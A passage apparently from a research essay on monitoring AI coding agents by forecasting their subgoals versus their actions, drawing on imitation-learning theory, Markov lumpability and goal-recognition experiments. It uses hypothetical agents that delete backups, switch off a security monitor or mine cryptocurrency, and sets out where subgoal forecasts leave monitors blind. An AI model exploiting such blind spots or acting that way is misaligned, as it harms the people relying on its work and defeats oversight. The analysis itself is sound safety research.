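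The bound does not include the length of the run, because the proof is based on whole runs. With 1,000 candidates, 1,000 recorded runs and $\delta = 0.05$, the bound is about 8%, whether a run lasts 20 actions or 2,000. The learner and the expert behave identically until their first disagreement, so the chance of a disagreement is the same in the learner's runs as in the expert's. The error measured on the recordings therefore carries over to runs that the learner generates.

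This is consistent with the earlier arithmetic, which assumed a 2% error per action at every run length. In the setting Foster and colleagues studied, longer runs provide more evidence about the same policy, so the error per action can fall. They tested the prediction on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game. As runs got longer, the imitator's shortfall, on a scale adjusted for run length, stayed the same or fell slightly.

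The result holds only if the candidate policies share parameters across steps. If the learner has to fit a separate policy for each step, the horizon matters again. It also matters if the payoff can grow with every step. In that case, the shortfall grows linearly with the horizon for a deterministic expert, and for a stochastic expert the number of demonstrations needed can grow with the square of the horizon.

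Agents built on language models usually choose their output at random from a distribution, so even a perfect model of such an agent cannot predict its exact actions with certainty. If the agent's most likely action has probability 0.98 at every step, a forecaster that knows the policy exactly will still predict all the actions in a 200-step run correctly only 1.8% of the time. More data would not improve this, but forecasting subgoals instead would help if the agent's random choices leave its subgoals unchanged.

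Even so, a flat model could make that subgoal forecast. Foster and colleagues also bound the distance between the learned and true distributions over whole runs, and this bound covers stochastic experts at any horizon. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) notes that this distance limits the error in the expected value of any score between 0 and 1 that depends on the run. One such score is 1 if the agent goes back to patching after validation and 0 if it doesn't. A flat model that meets the bound's conditions could therefore forecast subgoals accurately by simulating runs, as long as the observer can also simulate the environment.

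Rohatgi and colleagues show that the horizon $T$ matters again when no candidate policy matches the agent's. If the best candidate's squared distance from the truth is $\varepsilon^2$, the candidate with the lowest log loss can have a squared distance proportional to $\varepsilon^2 T$. Every method that sums per-step losses has a similar problem. A different estimator avoids it in principle but is computationally impractical.

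A model is mismatched with a policy if, for example, the policy depends on history but the model sees only the current state. A flat model that receives only the open file and the last result has this problem when it predicts an agent that follows options, whereas a hierarchical model keeps a belief about the current option. The argument that errors compound is therefore strongest against a flat model with too little memory and weaker against one that reads the whole transcript.

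The problem can be much worse for robots. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that errors can grow exponentially with the horizon when actions are continuous, and that longer demonstrations do not prevent this. Commands and tool calls are discrete, so the proof does not directly apply to coding agents. A more direct test is to measure how quickly agents depart from their declared plans as the plans get longer.

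### How many actions each subgoal covers

The figure of twenty actions per subgoal favours the subgoal forecast. The nine-step bug fix described earlier had six phases, or 1.5 actions per phase. At that ratio, with a 2% error rate per action, the subgoal forecast is more likely to be entirely right only if its error rate is below about 3% per phase. With the same 5% error rate per phase, all six phases would be right with probability 0.74, compared with 0.83 for all nine actions. An agent that alternates quickly between editing and testing has few consecutive actions to merge into each subgoal.

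An observer can choose broader subgoals so that each covers more actions, but forecasts of them are less informative. The observer also has fewer subgoals than actions to learn from. A hundred runs of the invented agent contain 20,000 actions but only 1,000 subgoals, which may raise the error per subgoal. Chen and colleagues warn that hierarchical behavioural cloning is itself vulnerable to compounding errors when demonstrations are limited.

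### Bottlenecks and branch points

Whether subgoals are much harder to predict than actions depends on where in the run the uncertainty lies. Suppose that 192 of the 200 actions are certain and the other eight are coin flips. The average error is still 2% per action. If each coin flip only determines which of two equivalent search commands the agent types, the subgoal forecast is always right. If each one determines the next subgoal, both forecasts are entirely right with probability $0.5^8 = 0.004$, so merging steps does not improve the forecast.

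Errors may grow more slowly when subgoals are bottlenecks, states that many different paths pass through. A coding agent may search for a faulty function in dozens of ways, but it has to edit some code before it can submit a fix. *Time-Agnostic Prediction* (Jayaraman, Ebert and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a robot arm that ends up holding an object in the air. The arm's exact path is hard to predict, but it must have picked the object up.

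They trained a network to predict such moments in video. A conventional predictor $G$ receives some frames $c$ and has to produce the frame at a set time. Theirs could match any frame $x_t$ in a range of times $\mathcal{T}$, and its loss was the error against the closest one:

$$\min_{t \in \mathcal{T}} \mathcal{E}\big(G(c), x_t\big).$$

In three simulated tasks, the network received the first and last frames and had to predict any one frame between them. Its error was 21% lower than that of a network trained to predict the middle frame for grasping an object, 26.5% lower for picking up and placing one, and 53.2% lower for pushing two objects. In the pushing task, about 60% of its predictions showed one object moved and the other still in place, which is a natural halfway point. The network trained to predict the middle frame produced such frames much less often.

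Some of this improvement probably comes from not having to say when a frame will occur. The score compared each prediction with the closest frame at any time, and only the new network had been trained for that. Jayaraman and colleagues also tested recordings of a real robot arm moving at random, which have no natural bottlenecks like a grasp. The error was still 22% lower (0.046 against 0.059), about the same gain as for grasping. In the main tests, the network also saw how each episode ended, which a forecaster would not know. When it received only the first frame, it produced images very close to the start unless it was given an explicit preference for later frames. A forecaster free to choose its own subgoals could similarly score well by naming ones that the agent is about to reach.

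Subgoal predictions can also fail at branch points, where one low-level observation changes the rest of the plan. For example, a test might fail because a package is missing, and the agent might then spend the next thirty actions repairing its installation instead of fixing the bug. An observer who did not foresee that error would mispredict the subgoals as well as the commands.

In *Subgoal Search For Complex Reasoning Tasks*, Czechowski, Odrzygóźdź and colleagues (2021) studied problems where both effects may be present. Their program solves puzzles by predicting states three or four steps closer to the solution and searching among them. It did better than comparable programs that searched one action at a time. The researchers speculate that judging more distant states lets the search "leap over" noise in its estimates of progress. They also warn that in reasoning problems a small change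 to a state can completely alter its meaning. In the box-pushing game Sokoban, for instance, some moves cannot be undone.

These results are about planning, which tolerates more wrong guesses than forecasting does. The program proposes up to four subgoals at a time and discards any it cannot find a way to reach. It succeeds if one of the remaining subgoals leads to a solution, whereas a forecaster has to identify the subgoal that a particular agent will choose.

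### When a coarse description predicts its own future

The calculation for ten subgoals treats them as a sequence that an observer can forecast without going back to the underlying actions. The theory of Markov chains specifies when this is possible. In a Markov chain, the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current state. Suppose that an observer groups the states into blocks and records only the current block. The grouping is strongly lumpable if any two states $x$ and $x'$ in the same block have the same total probability of moving into each block $B$:

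$$\sum_{y \in B} P(x,y) = \sum_{y \in B} P(x',y).$$

*Nonequilibrium Statistical Mechanics* (2026) sets out Kemeny and Snell's theorem that the sequence of blocks is a Markov chain for every starting distribution if and only if the grouping is strongly lumpable. When the grouping is not strongly lumpable, earlier blocks or details within the current block can help predict the next one. Most ways of coarsening a Markov chain destroy the Markov property, according to *Software in the natural world* (2024).

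The label "validate" is an example of a grouping that is not lumpable, because it covers two situations with different probabilities for the next subgoal. Suppose an agent's tests pass with probability 0.6 when it starts validating, and repeating them gives the same result. If the tests passed, the agent next submits with probability 0.8 or validates again with probability 0.2. If they failed, it returns to patching with probability 0.4 or validates again with probability 0.6.

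An observer who sees only the labels can still learn something from how long the agent has been validating, because it tends to keep testing after a failure:

| Validation steps in a row | Next: submit | Next: patch | Next: validate again |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.48 | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| 2 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.47 |
| 3 | 0.11 | 0.34 | 0.54 |

Submission is three times as likely as another patch after one step, but only a third as likely after three. A model that uses only the current label would assign a probability of 0.34 to submission and 0.23 to patching, regardless of the number of steps. Removing the step counts from a sequence of phases, as some researchers do, discards the evidence that distinguishes these cases.

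One remedy is to remember more labels. *Lumpings of Markov chains, entropy rate preservation, and higher-order lumpability* (Geiger and Temmel, 2012) defines a grouping as strongly $k$-lumpable if the last $k$ labels always suffice. No fixed $k$ is exactly enough in this example, because the agent can validate any number of times in a row, but three or four labels would probably do in practice. Statistical tests of Markov order can estimate how many past labels are needed to predict a real agent's runs.

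Another remedy is to split the label into "validate, passed" and "validate, failed". This restores the Markov property here, but the forecaster then has to predict test results, the kind of detail subgoals were supposed to leave out. A hierarchical model can instead treat the result as hidden and infer it from the agent's behaviour.

A grouping can also be lumpable without making forecasts any easier. Geiger and Temmel give conditions under which the labels keep the full entropy rate (average unpredictability per step) of the original chain. Similarly, when eight coin flips determine the next subgoal, the labels keep all the uncertainty in the actions.

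### Correcting for base rates

A forecaster's raw accuracy tends to rise when there are fewer categories. A random guess among four phases is right 25% of the time, compared with 2% among fifty commands. Uneven category frequencies can also raise accuracy. If 60% of an agent's steps are validation, a forecaster that always predicts "validate" is right 60% of the time.

A standard correction compares accuracy with what a simple baseline achieves on the same categories:

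$$\text{skill} = \frac{\text{accuracy} - \text{baseline accuracy}}{1 - \text{baseline accuracy}}.$$

A score of 0 means no improvement on the baseline, and 1 means perfect prediction. Suppose a forecaster correctly predicts 70% of subgoals, with a baseline of 60%, and 40% of actions, with a baseline of 10%. Its score is 0.25 on subgoals and 0.33 on actions. It achieves more of the possible improvement over the baseline on actions, even though it is right more often about subgoals.

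The baseline must match how the observer counts. If each subgoal lasts twenty actions and the forecaster labels every step, predicting that the current subgoal will continue is right about 95% of the time. If repeated labels are merged, that prediction always fails because the next label is always different. The baseline for merged labels should instead be the one mentioned earlier, the most common successor of the current subgoal. Forecasts of whole runs need a baseline too. If 60% of an agent's runs follow the same ten subgoals, a forecaster that always predicts that sequence will match the 0.60 in the opening example without looking at the run.

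This correction doesn't show whether an explicit hierarchy helped, which still requires a comparison with a flat model's converted forecasts.

### When each subgoal ends

An observer can correctly predict the order of the next ten subgoals and still not know which one the agent will be pursuing at a given moment. Suppose the observer is certain of the order, and each subgoal has a constant 5% chance of ending after each action, so subgoals last twenty actions on average. The best guess for action 90 is that the agent will be on its fifth subgoal, but that guess is right only about 20% of the time, because uncertainty about when each subgoal ends carries over to all the later ones.

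Subgoals with more regular lengths are easier to time. If their lengths have a standard deviation of three actions, the same guess is right about 88% of the time. The timing error still grows in proportion to the square root of the number of subgoals completed, if their lengths are independent. An unexpected extra round of patching and validation would also delay everything after it.

The order of subgoals is enough for some purposes, such as checking whether an agent will test its fix before submitting it. But an observer who has to step in before a particular action also needs to know when the subgoal containing it will begin. The ten-subgoal forecast, which has a 0.60 chance of being right, does not include that timing.

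## What a subgoal forecast leaves open about harmful actions

An observer who knows exactly which subgoal an agent will pursue, and when, may still not know whether the agent is about to do damage. A subgoal is a result, and harm often depends on the actions the agent takes to reach it. If the observer knows nothing else that determines those actions, the forecast is the same before a harmful run as before a harmless one, so the observer can't use it to tell which is coming.

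In symbols, let $z$ be the subgoal, let $m$ range over the ways of reaching it, and let $g(m)$ be 1 if $m$ is harmful and 0 if it isn't. Then

$$\Pr(\text{harm} \mid z) = \sum_m \Pr(m \mid z)\,g(m).$$

A subgoal forecast gives $z$ but not $\Pr(m \mid z)$. If some ways of reaching the subgoal are harmful and others are harmless, the forecast alone is compatible with any probability of harm from 0 to 1.

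### An agent that frees disk space

Suppose an agent's task is to free disk space. In 97% of runs it deletes caches (temporary files that programs can recreate), in 2% it compresses old logs, and in 1% it deletes backups. The subgoal is the same every time, so a forecaster that always predicts "free disk space" is always right and has a log loss of zero. But it gives no warning that the agent might delete backups, which happens at least once in 100 independent runs with probability $1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 0.63$.

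Forecasting actions does not automatically solve the problem. A forecaster that names only the most likely action would predict "delete caches" every time. It would be right in 97% of runs but miss every deletion of backups. The observer needs the probabilities of the less likely actions too. The forecast must also include each action's arguments, because the commands that delete a cache and a backup may differ only in the folder name. A forecast can merge steps and still distinguish the two deletions, but not if it drops that name.

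Sometimes the observer can rule out a harmful method using information from outside the forecast. For example, if the agent's account has no permission to change the backup folder, the observer can rule out this harm. A narrower subgoal, such as "free disk space by deleting caches", also leaves less doubt about the method. But the forecaster then has to predict the method too, which lowers its accuracy from 100% to at most 97%.

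### What the model of an option omits

An option includes a policy, so it does specify the means. They disappear when a planner replaces the option with a model of its consequences. For each state $s$ in which option $o$ can start, the model that Sutton and colleagues use has two parts. One is the expected total reward until the option ends. The other is a weight for each possible end state $s'$:

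$$p^o_{ss'} = \sum_{k=1}^{\infty} p(s',k)\,\gamma^k,$$

where $p(s',k)$ is the probability that the option ends in $s'$ after $k$ steps. The discount $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later endings count for less, so one number combines where the option ends with how long it takes.

If deleting the backups takes two actions and $\gamma = 0.9$, the end state with free space and no backups has a weight of $0.01 \times 0.9^2 = 0.0081$. So the model represents the loss, as long as the state records whether the backups exist. If the state records only that there is now enough free space, all three methods lead to the same end state, and the model does not represent the harm.

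Some harms don't show in the end state, however detailed its description. An agent that needs to share a file with another program might make a private folder public for a minute and then restore the setting. A stranger could have copied the folder in that minute without changing its final state. The reward part of the model would reflect this only if the reward penalised exposure, and even then a single total would not show what had happened.

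Planning methods that use such models treat each option as a single opaque step from its start to its end. Sutton and colleagues show that an agent can do better by examining the states within an option and interrupting it when switching to another has a higher value. An observer who wants to stop a harmful option midway also needs access to those intermediate states, which the model doesn't contain.

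### Choosing the means and watching someone else choose

Planners can reasonably leave out the means because they will choose them later. Wolfe's *Hierarchical Methods for Optimal Long-Term Planning* describes the "angelic" semantics that he introduced with Bhaskara Marthi and Stuart Russell in 2007 for high-level actions that an agent can carry out in many ways. Under these semantics, a high-level plan counts as working if at least one way of carrying it out works, because the planner is free to pick that one. The planner can therefore establish that "free disk space, then install the update" will succeed without first considering every sequence of commands.

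Vega-Brown and Roy (2018), in *Admissible Abstractions for Near-optimal Task and Motion Planning*, use a version with costs. They treat a high-level action $\mathbf{a}$ as a set of primitive plans, and define its value between two states as the cost of the cheapest plan in the set:

$$V_{\mathbf{a}}(s,s') = \inf_{m \in M_{\mathbf{a}}(s,s')} \text{cost}(m).$$

Here $M_{\mathbf{a}}(s,s')$ contains the ways of carrying out $\mathbf{a}$ that lead from $s$ to $s'$. The planner can discard a high-level plan without examining it if another is sure to be possible and to score better on the planner's objective wherever the first is possible. Using this method, the planner found near-optimal routes for a simulated robot that had to press switches to open doors, in problems with $10^{13}$ states.

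The same method would mislead an observer. Suppose that plans are compared by the time someone will spend on repairs: none after deleting caches, one hour after compressing logs, and 200 hours after deleting backups. The angelic value of "free disk space" is then zero. That is correct for a planner that wants to minimise repairs, but the observer is watching an agent that may choose another option, perhaps for speed or by mistake. The worst case is 200 hours, and the average, weighted by how often the agent actually uses each option, is about two. Vega-Brown and Roy also calculate an upper bound, but in this example it would limit the repair time for the best plan from the least favourable starting state, not for the worst plan. A high-level action that has a harmless plan from every starting state can have a low upper bound however destructive its other plans are.

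The opposite assumption, that choices go as badly as possible, is called demonic. *Inductive Reachability Witnesses* (2020), a paper on program analysis, distinguishes whether some run reaches a given set of states from whether every run does. It also points out that "angelic" and "demonic" can swap meanings depending on whether those states are desirable. For the disk, a planner needs one run that frees enough space. An observer who wants to be sure that the backups are safe has to consider every way of carrying out the subgoal and establish that none of them deletes the backups.

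Some planning research tracks every way an agent could carry out a high-level action. *Abstract Reasoning for Planning* (Clement, 2006) describes labels that summarise everything a high-level action might need or cause under any of its possible refinements, without identifying which refinement causes what. A planner can use these labels to find high-level plans that succeed however the agent carries them out. The labels distinguish definite effects from potential ones, so "free disk space" would be labelled "must increase free space" and "may delete backups".

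Such labels require a complete list of the ways to carry out each action, which an observer rarely has for a language-model agent with access to a command line. A 1% risk and a 50% risk also get the same label. An agent with broad permissions could delete backups while pursuing almost any subgoal, so an observer who stopped it at every "may" label would interrupt it constantly.

A summary also covers only the effects that its vocabulary can express. *Abstracting Situation Calculus Action Theories* (2024) calls an abstraction complete if, whenever the detailed theory entails that some way of carrying out a sequence of high-level actions achieves a condition, the high-level theory entails that the condition holds afterwards. Suppose one method of carrying out "free disk space" deletes the backups and another keeps them. A complete high-level theory that could describe backups would have to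 conclude both that they are gone and that they are intact. The designer could avoid this contradiction by splitting the action in two, one version for each outcome, or by leaving backups out of the high-level vocabulary, because the requirement applies only to what that vocabulary can express. With the second option, the abstraction could be complete by this definition and contain nothing about backups.

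### Four kinds of harm

When an agent deletes backups to free space, the harm lies in how it achieves the subgoal. How well subgoal forecasts predict other harms depends on where those harms lie.

| Where the harm lies | Example | Forecast of actions, with arguments | Forecast of subgoals |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the means | Deleting backups to free disk space | Can show it | Cannot show it |
| In the subgoal itself | Switching off a security monitor | Can show it, perhaps only shortly before | Can show it, perhaps much earlier |
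| In a combination of harmless steps | Reading salary data, then posting a summary publicly | Can show it if it covers both steps together | Can show it if the labels record which data the agent used |
| In a subgoal missing from the vocabulary | A coding agent mining cryptocurrency | Can show the commands | Cannot name it |

When the subgoal itself is harmful, a subgoal forecast may be more useful than a forecast of primitive actions. To switch off a monitor, an agent might open a settings file, change a line and restart a service, all routine actions. An observer who correctly forecasts "switch off the monitor" several subgoals ahead can step in before the agent opens the file.

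Some steps are harmless separately but harmful together, and predicting that harm requires a joint forecast. Suppose an agent reads salary data in 10% of runs and posts something publicly in 10% of runs. It might do both in 10% of runs or in none, and separate probabilities for the two steps can't distinguish these cases, even if each is exactly right. The steps may also be far apart. If the agent reads the data at step 5 and posts at step 150, a forecast of the next five actions will never contain both, but a forecast of the next few subgoals might. Its labels would need to be as specific as "analyse salary data" and "publish the analysis", because "analyse data" and "publish results" would fit thousands of harmless runs.

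Interfaces that ask people to approve an agent's actions can have similar gaps. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) gives the example of an approval request labelled "Update customer record" when the agent will directly modify a production database, which is a harm in the means. It also describes a single approval button for a sequence in which one agent calls a payment service, another changes financial records and another sends notifications. Each agent's display may show only its own tools, so no one sees the whole chain. Nguyen et al. compiled these threats by prompting a generative model and having an expert review the results, so the list shows how such mistakes could happen but not how often they do.

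An unlisted subgoal causes a different error. The forecaster's probabilities add up to 1 over the subgoals it lists, so it has to attribute the agent's behaviour to one of them. Suppose it lists only "reproduce" and "patch" and gives them equal probability. The agent connects to a cryptocurrency-mining server, an action with probability 0.001 under "reproduce" and 0.0001 under "patch". After rescaling, the forecaster assigns a 91% probability to the agent reproducing a bug.

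Before rescaling, the action's total probability under the two subgoals was only 0.00055, or about 1 in 1,800, which suggests that neither subgoal explains it. An observer could raise an alarm whenever this figure is unusually low for the agent, but the alarm would come only after the action, and unusual actions are often harmless. Adding a subgoal called "other" to the vocabulary lets the forecaster cover behaviour that no listed subgoal explains, but an observer can't tell from a forecast of "other" whether to worry.

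### Can the rest of the model supply the means?

The missing-means argument applies to forecasts that report only subgoals, not to every model that includes them. Hierarchical behaviour models also include a low-level policy $\pi_{\text{lo}}(a \mid s, o)$ for the actions within a subgoal. An observer could use this policy to calculate, for example, that an agent with the subgoal "free disk space" deletes backups 1% of the time.

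But the observer has to learn the low-level policy from recorded runs, which may not include rare ways of reaching a subgoal. With 100 runs of the disk task, there is a 37% chance that the agent never deletes backups, and a model fitted to the observed frequencies would then give deletion a probability of zero. A more cautious observer could conclude with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 3%. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 10,000 with the same confidence would take about 30,000 harmless runs.

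The difficulty also affects flat models, but dividing the data by subgoal can make it worse. In the method of Le and colleagues, each subpolicy learns only from the stretches of behaviour labelled with its subgoal. If an agent frees disk space in one run out of twenty, 2,000 runs give that subpolicy only 100 examples. A flat model may also be able to learn from the deletion commands the agent uses in other parts of its work.

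Ordinary scores also give little incentive to predict rare actions accurately. In the disk example, a forecaster that knows the true frequencies averages a log loss of 0.222 bits per run. One that puts the deletion of backups at 0.1% instead of 1%, and gives the difference to caches, averages 0.242 bits, which is only 0.02 bits worse even though it understates the risk tenfold.

It takes far fewer runs to estimate how often the agent does something destructive than to learn which destructive command it will use. If the 1% consists of ten different destructive commands, each with probability 0.1%, there is a 63% chance that at least one of them appears in 100 runs, but a given command has less than a 10% chance of appearing.

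### Attaching a harm probability to each subgoal

This suggests a repair, which is to forecast each subgoal together with the probability that the agent will cause harm while pursuing it. For the disk task, the forecast would be "free disk space, with a 1% chance of destroying data". Let $g(s,a)$ be 1 if action $a$ is harmful in state $s$ and 0 otherwise. The probability of at least one harmful action from state $s$ until option $o$ ends is

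$$h_o(s) = \sum_a \pi_{\text{lo}}(a \mid s,o)\Big[g(s,a) + \big(1-g(s,a)\big)\sum_{s'}P(s' \mid s,a)\big(1-\beta_o(s')\big)h_o(s')\Big].$$

If an action causes harm, the option has caused harm regardless of what follows. Otherwise, the action leads to a new state, from which the option may continue with a probability of harm that depends on that state.

The observer can estimate $h_o$ for each subgoal from how often it led to harm in recorded runs, without knowing the policy or the environment's probabilities. Someone first has to decide what counts as harm and mark it in those runs, at the level of primitive actions. For several subgoals in a row with harm probabilities $h_1, \dots, h_n$, the chance that at least one leads to harm is $1 - \prod_i (1-h_i)$ if the risks are independent. Ten subgoals with a 1% risk each give a 9.6% chance of harm.

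This quantity is closely related to the general value function, which predicts the total of a chosen signal under a given policy. *Horde* (Sutton, Modayil and colleagues, 2011) used many such functions at once to learn long-term predictions on a mobile robot. Each function has its own policy, reward, rule for ending and final reward, none of which need match the robot's main task. To obtain $h_o$, the observer would use the option's policy and set the ordinary reward to zero. The prediction would end when the option ends or when harm occurs, with a final reward of 1 for harm and 0 otherwise, and no discounting.

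The count of harmful actions should end at the first one, so that its expected value is the probability of harm. Chung and colleagues point out that a general value function that adds up a yes-or-no signal over time isn't a probability and can exceed 1. If the agent deletes 200 backup files, one at a time, in 1% of runs, the expected number of harmful actions is 2, but the probability of harm is 0.01. In their Sokoban tests, Chung and colleagues avoid this by predicting only whether an event occurs within a fixed number of steps. A harm probability for each subgoal instead covers whether harm occurs before the subgoal ends.

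An observer might want separate probabilities for destroying data, exposing it and spending money under every subgoal on the list. Computing that many predictions need not be an obstacle. *Scaling Life-long Off-policy Learning* (White, Modayil and Sutton, 2012) reports that earlier work had shown a mobile robot could accurately learn thousands of general value functions in real time while following a single policy. Rare harms would still be hard to forecast, because no learning rule can estimate the frequency of an event from data in which it never occurs.

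The repair is designed for harm in how an agent reaches a subgoal, and it covers other harms less well. It does not help with a subgoal missing from the vocabulary, because there is no entry to attach a probability to. It covers a harmful combination of individually harmless steps only if they all fall within one subgoal, or if $s$ records enough of the run for the observer to mark the later step as harmful.

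A single probability for each subgoal also doesn't show which runs are riskier than others. If the agent deletes backups in 1% of the runs in which it frees disk space, and each deletion takes 200 hours to repair, it would be worth spending five minutes checking every such run, though 99 checks in 100 would find nothing. The observer can be more selective by updating the probability as the agent acts. Suppose that the agent lists the contents of the backup folder beforehand in 90% of the runs in which it deletes backups, and also lists them in 3% of the runs in which it leaves backups alone. Once it lists the folder, the probability that it will delete backups rises from 1% to 23%. An observer who checks only at that point would check about four runs in every 100 and catch nine deletions in ten, but would have to watch the agent's primitive actions.

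## Experiments on people and planning programs

Experiments are needed to find out whether an agent's subgoals are easier to predict than its actions, because the answer depends on how the agent behaves. Researchers have often tested planning programs and people because their goals are easier to check than an AI agent's. A planning program pursues the goal it was given, and researchers can assign a person a task or ask onlookers what the person seems to be doing. Two of these experiments also compare a hierarchical model with a flat one on the same data.

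### Recognising several levels at once

Blaylock and Allen (2006), in *Fast Hierarchical Goal Schema Recognition*, built a program that infers, after each action, an agent's final goal and every subgoal beneath it. They generated 5,000 emergency-management plans by giving a planner random goals and starting situations. The plans averaged 9.5 actions each and together included 10 types of final goal, 28 types of subgoal and 30 types of action. Subgoals could be nested up to nine levels deep.

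The program is a cascaded hidden Markov model, a stack of hidden Markov models in which each level's hidden state serves as the observation for the level above. The bottom level infers the smallest subgoal from the action, the next level infers a larger subgoal from that, and so on up to the final goal. The belief update is the one described earlier, except that an upper level has to average over uncertain observations:

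$$\alpha_{d,t}(j) \;\propto\; \Big[\sum_i \alpha_{d,t-1}(i)\,a_{ij}\Big]\Big[\sum_k \alpha_{d+1,t}(k)\,b_{jk}\Big].$$

Here $d$ is the level, counted from the top, $a_{ij}$ is the probability of moving from subgoal $i$ to subgoal $j$, and $b_{jk}$ is the probability of the smaller subgoal $k$ under $j$. All levels update after every action, which keeps the calculation fast but also means that once a subgoal has lasted two actions, the model has no record of which subgoal came before it. Early results were mediocre, so Blaylock and Allen also made the probabilities at every level depend on the last two actions.

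The program was trained on 4,500 plans and tested on the other 500. It made a prediction only when the probability was above 0.7 for one guess, or above 0.95 for two guesses combined. Precision is the share of its predictions that were correct, and recall is the share of all opportunities on which it made a correct prediction.

| Level | Precision, one guess | Recall, one guess | Recall, two guesses |
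|---|---|---|---|
| Final goal, flat program | 95.6% | 55.2% | 58.7% |
| Final goal, cascaded program | 85.6% | 58.6% | 62.0% |
| Subgoal, level 1 | 84.3% | 54.8% | 77.3% |
| Subgoal, level 2 | 89.3% | 46.3% | 64.3% |
| Subgoal, level 3 | 74.8% | 42.8% | 80.1% |
| Subgoal, level 4 | 78.7% | 53.5% | 73.2% |

Blaylock and Allen argue that a program of this kind may be able to identify subgoals while the final goal is still unclear. The one-guess results offer little support for this, since recall at these four levels is lower than for the final goal. With two guesses, recall is higher at all four levels than for the final goal, so the program could often narrow a subgoal down to two candidates when it could not do the same for the final goal. But the program sometimes recognised subgoals late. When its single guess settled on the right level-3 subgoal, it did so after an average of 2.7 of the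 subgoal's 3.5 actions.

The flat program, which infers the final goal directly from the actions, was clearly more precise about that goal. Blaylock and Allen attribute this partly to information the cascaded program loses by inferring the final goal from uncertain subgoals, but they caution that its task is also harder. They suggest that the flat program could infer the final goal and the cascaded one the subgoals. Both programs recognise current goals and do not forecast later ones.

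### Inferring subgoals from detours

The cascaded program learned from plans with labelled subgoals. Nakahashi, Baker and Tenenbaum (2016), in *Modeling Human Understanding of Complex Intentional Action*, inferred subgoals without labels by assuming that people take efficient routes. If someone goes out of their way to reach a place, that place is probably a subgoal.

Their test was a simulated warehouse, where a worker collects items on the way to a destination. Each job has one or more item lists, and the worker must collect everything on one of them. The worker may also pick up any item that lies on the way, so an item's presence on a path doesn't prove that it was on the list. The model gives each move $a$ from position $s$ a probability

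$$P(a \mid s, g) \propto \exp\big(\beta\, Q_g(s,a)\big),$$

where $Q_g$ is the value of the move for reaching subgoal $g$, and $\beta$ sets how reliably the worker chooses the best move. It then looks for item lists that explain all the paths together. It uses a Dirichlet process, a prior that allows any number of lists but can favour explanations with few.

Nakahashi and colleagues showed 29 adults eight paths for each of 22 jobs and asked them which item lists the job had. The model's probabilities correlated at 0.973 with the share of people who chose each list. The correlation was only 0.644 for a version that analysed each path separately, and 0.495 for a rule that copied down every item on a path. In one job, every path detoured to item 5 and also passed other items. People and the full model inferred a single list containing only item 5, while the simpler methods inferred extra lists.

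To test accuracy rather than agreement with people, Nakahashi and colleagues also simulated a helper that watched a worker start a job and fetched one of the items the worker still needed. The helper had to predict a subgoal that the worker had not yet reached. After learning from only a few earlier paths, it performed almost as well as a helper that knew the lists of required items. However, the simulated workers always took the best route, which suits a model that assumes efficiency. The competing models also inferred subgoals, so the experiment doesn't show whether a model without subgoals would have done worse.

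A model that assumes people act efficiently can make poor inferences about their goals when they act out of habit. *GRAIL* (Elhadad, Meneguzzi and Mirsky, 2026) gives the example of someone who always walks to the grocery through a park to the north, although a route that starts eastward is just as short. If this person sets off to the east, they are probably going to work, but a model that considers only efficiency gives work and the grocery equal probability.

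GRAIL instead learns a separate policy $\pi_g$ for each candidate goal from recordings of the actor pursuing it. It then compares the actions in a new run with those each policy would have taken,

$$S_g = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \big\|\pi_g(s_t) - a_t\big\|^2,$$

and picks the goal with the highest score. Elhadad and colleagues tested it on a small grid with up to six goals and on a simulated robot arm with up to four. They measured performance by F1, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1. When the actor on the grid took efficient but habitual routes, GRAIL was nearly perfect, while a method that learned an optimal policy for each goal scored 0.3 to 0.5. The gain was about 0.1 to 0.3 when the actor made needless turns, and up to 0.4 when the robot arm's movements were noisy. With clean, optimal arm movements, GRAIL was level with the older approach or slightly worse.

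An observer of an AI agent could use the same method to learn the agent's habits, including its inefficient ones. But the method needs recordings labelled with the agent's goal, and it can only choose among goals that appear in them. Elhadad and colleagues also recognise only one goal per run, so their results do not show how well the method would recognise a series of subgoals.

### Forecasting movement with and without a goal

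Basketball data allow a more direct test of whether predicting a goal helps predict the actions that lead to it. In *Generating Long-term Trajectories Using Deep Hierarchical Networks*, Zheng, Yue and Lucey (2017) trained networks on 130,000 recorded tracks of professional players and tested them on another 13,000. A flat network predicted a player's next velocity from a 17 × 17 grid of possibilities. The hierarchical network also predicted the area of the court the player was heading for, and used that prediction to give more weight to velocities in suitable directions. Nobody had recorded the players' intentions, so Zheng and colleagues used the next place where a player stopped as the target.

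The hierarchical network predicted 33.7% of next movements correctly, compared with 25.8% for a flat network with memory. Three steps later the figures were 30.5% and 24.4%, so the hierarchical network's lead shrank from 7.9 to 6.1 percentage points. If a goal helped mainly by preventing errors from building up, the lead should have grown. But these forecasts reach at most about half a second ahead, which may be too short for the effect to appear.

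The predicted target area was correct only about 10% of the time. That figure is hard to interpret, because the labels were rough and the network's final training did not aim to match them. Still, it means that a goal layer can improve action forecasts without giving an observer a reliable forecast of the goal. Adding a hierarchy also does not guarantee good action forecasts. Another version, which also learned from the target labels but connected its predictions differently, got only 26.9% of next movements right.

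Zheng and colleagues also tested longer forecasts by having the networks continue 25 recorded tracks. Seven professional sports analysts compared animations of the results. Most of them found the hierarchical network's version more realistic than the flat network's in 21 cases, and more realistic than the player's real movements in 11. The analysts judged only realism, so a forecast could win by showing a plausible run to the wrong part of the court.

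Search-and-rescue experiments cover much longer stretches of behaviour. Participants move through a damaged building in the video game Minecraft and treat as many victims as they can. In *Predicting Human Strategies in Simulated Search and Rescue Task*, Jain, Gupta and colleagues (2020) trained their predictors on artificial "faux human" players because recordings of people are scarce, and compared the predictors with human observers.

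Zhang, Lieffers and Pyarelal (2022), in *Using Features at Multiple Temporal and Spatial Resolutions to Predict Human Behavior*, used ten-minute missions of about 1,000 primitive actions each. They predicted which victim or exit the player was heading for, and whether the next victim the player treated would be critically injured. One model took as input how the last six moves had changed the player's distance from each possible goal, and which room the player was in. Another took the distances and a coarse history of the mission, which listed the rooms visited and the victims left in each.

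| Mission difficulty | Current goal, recent moves only | Current goal, with history | Next victim, recent moves only | Next victim, with history |
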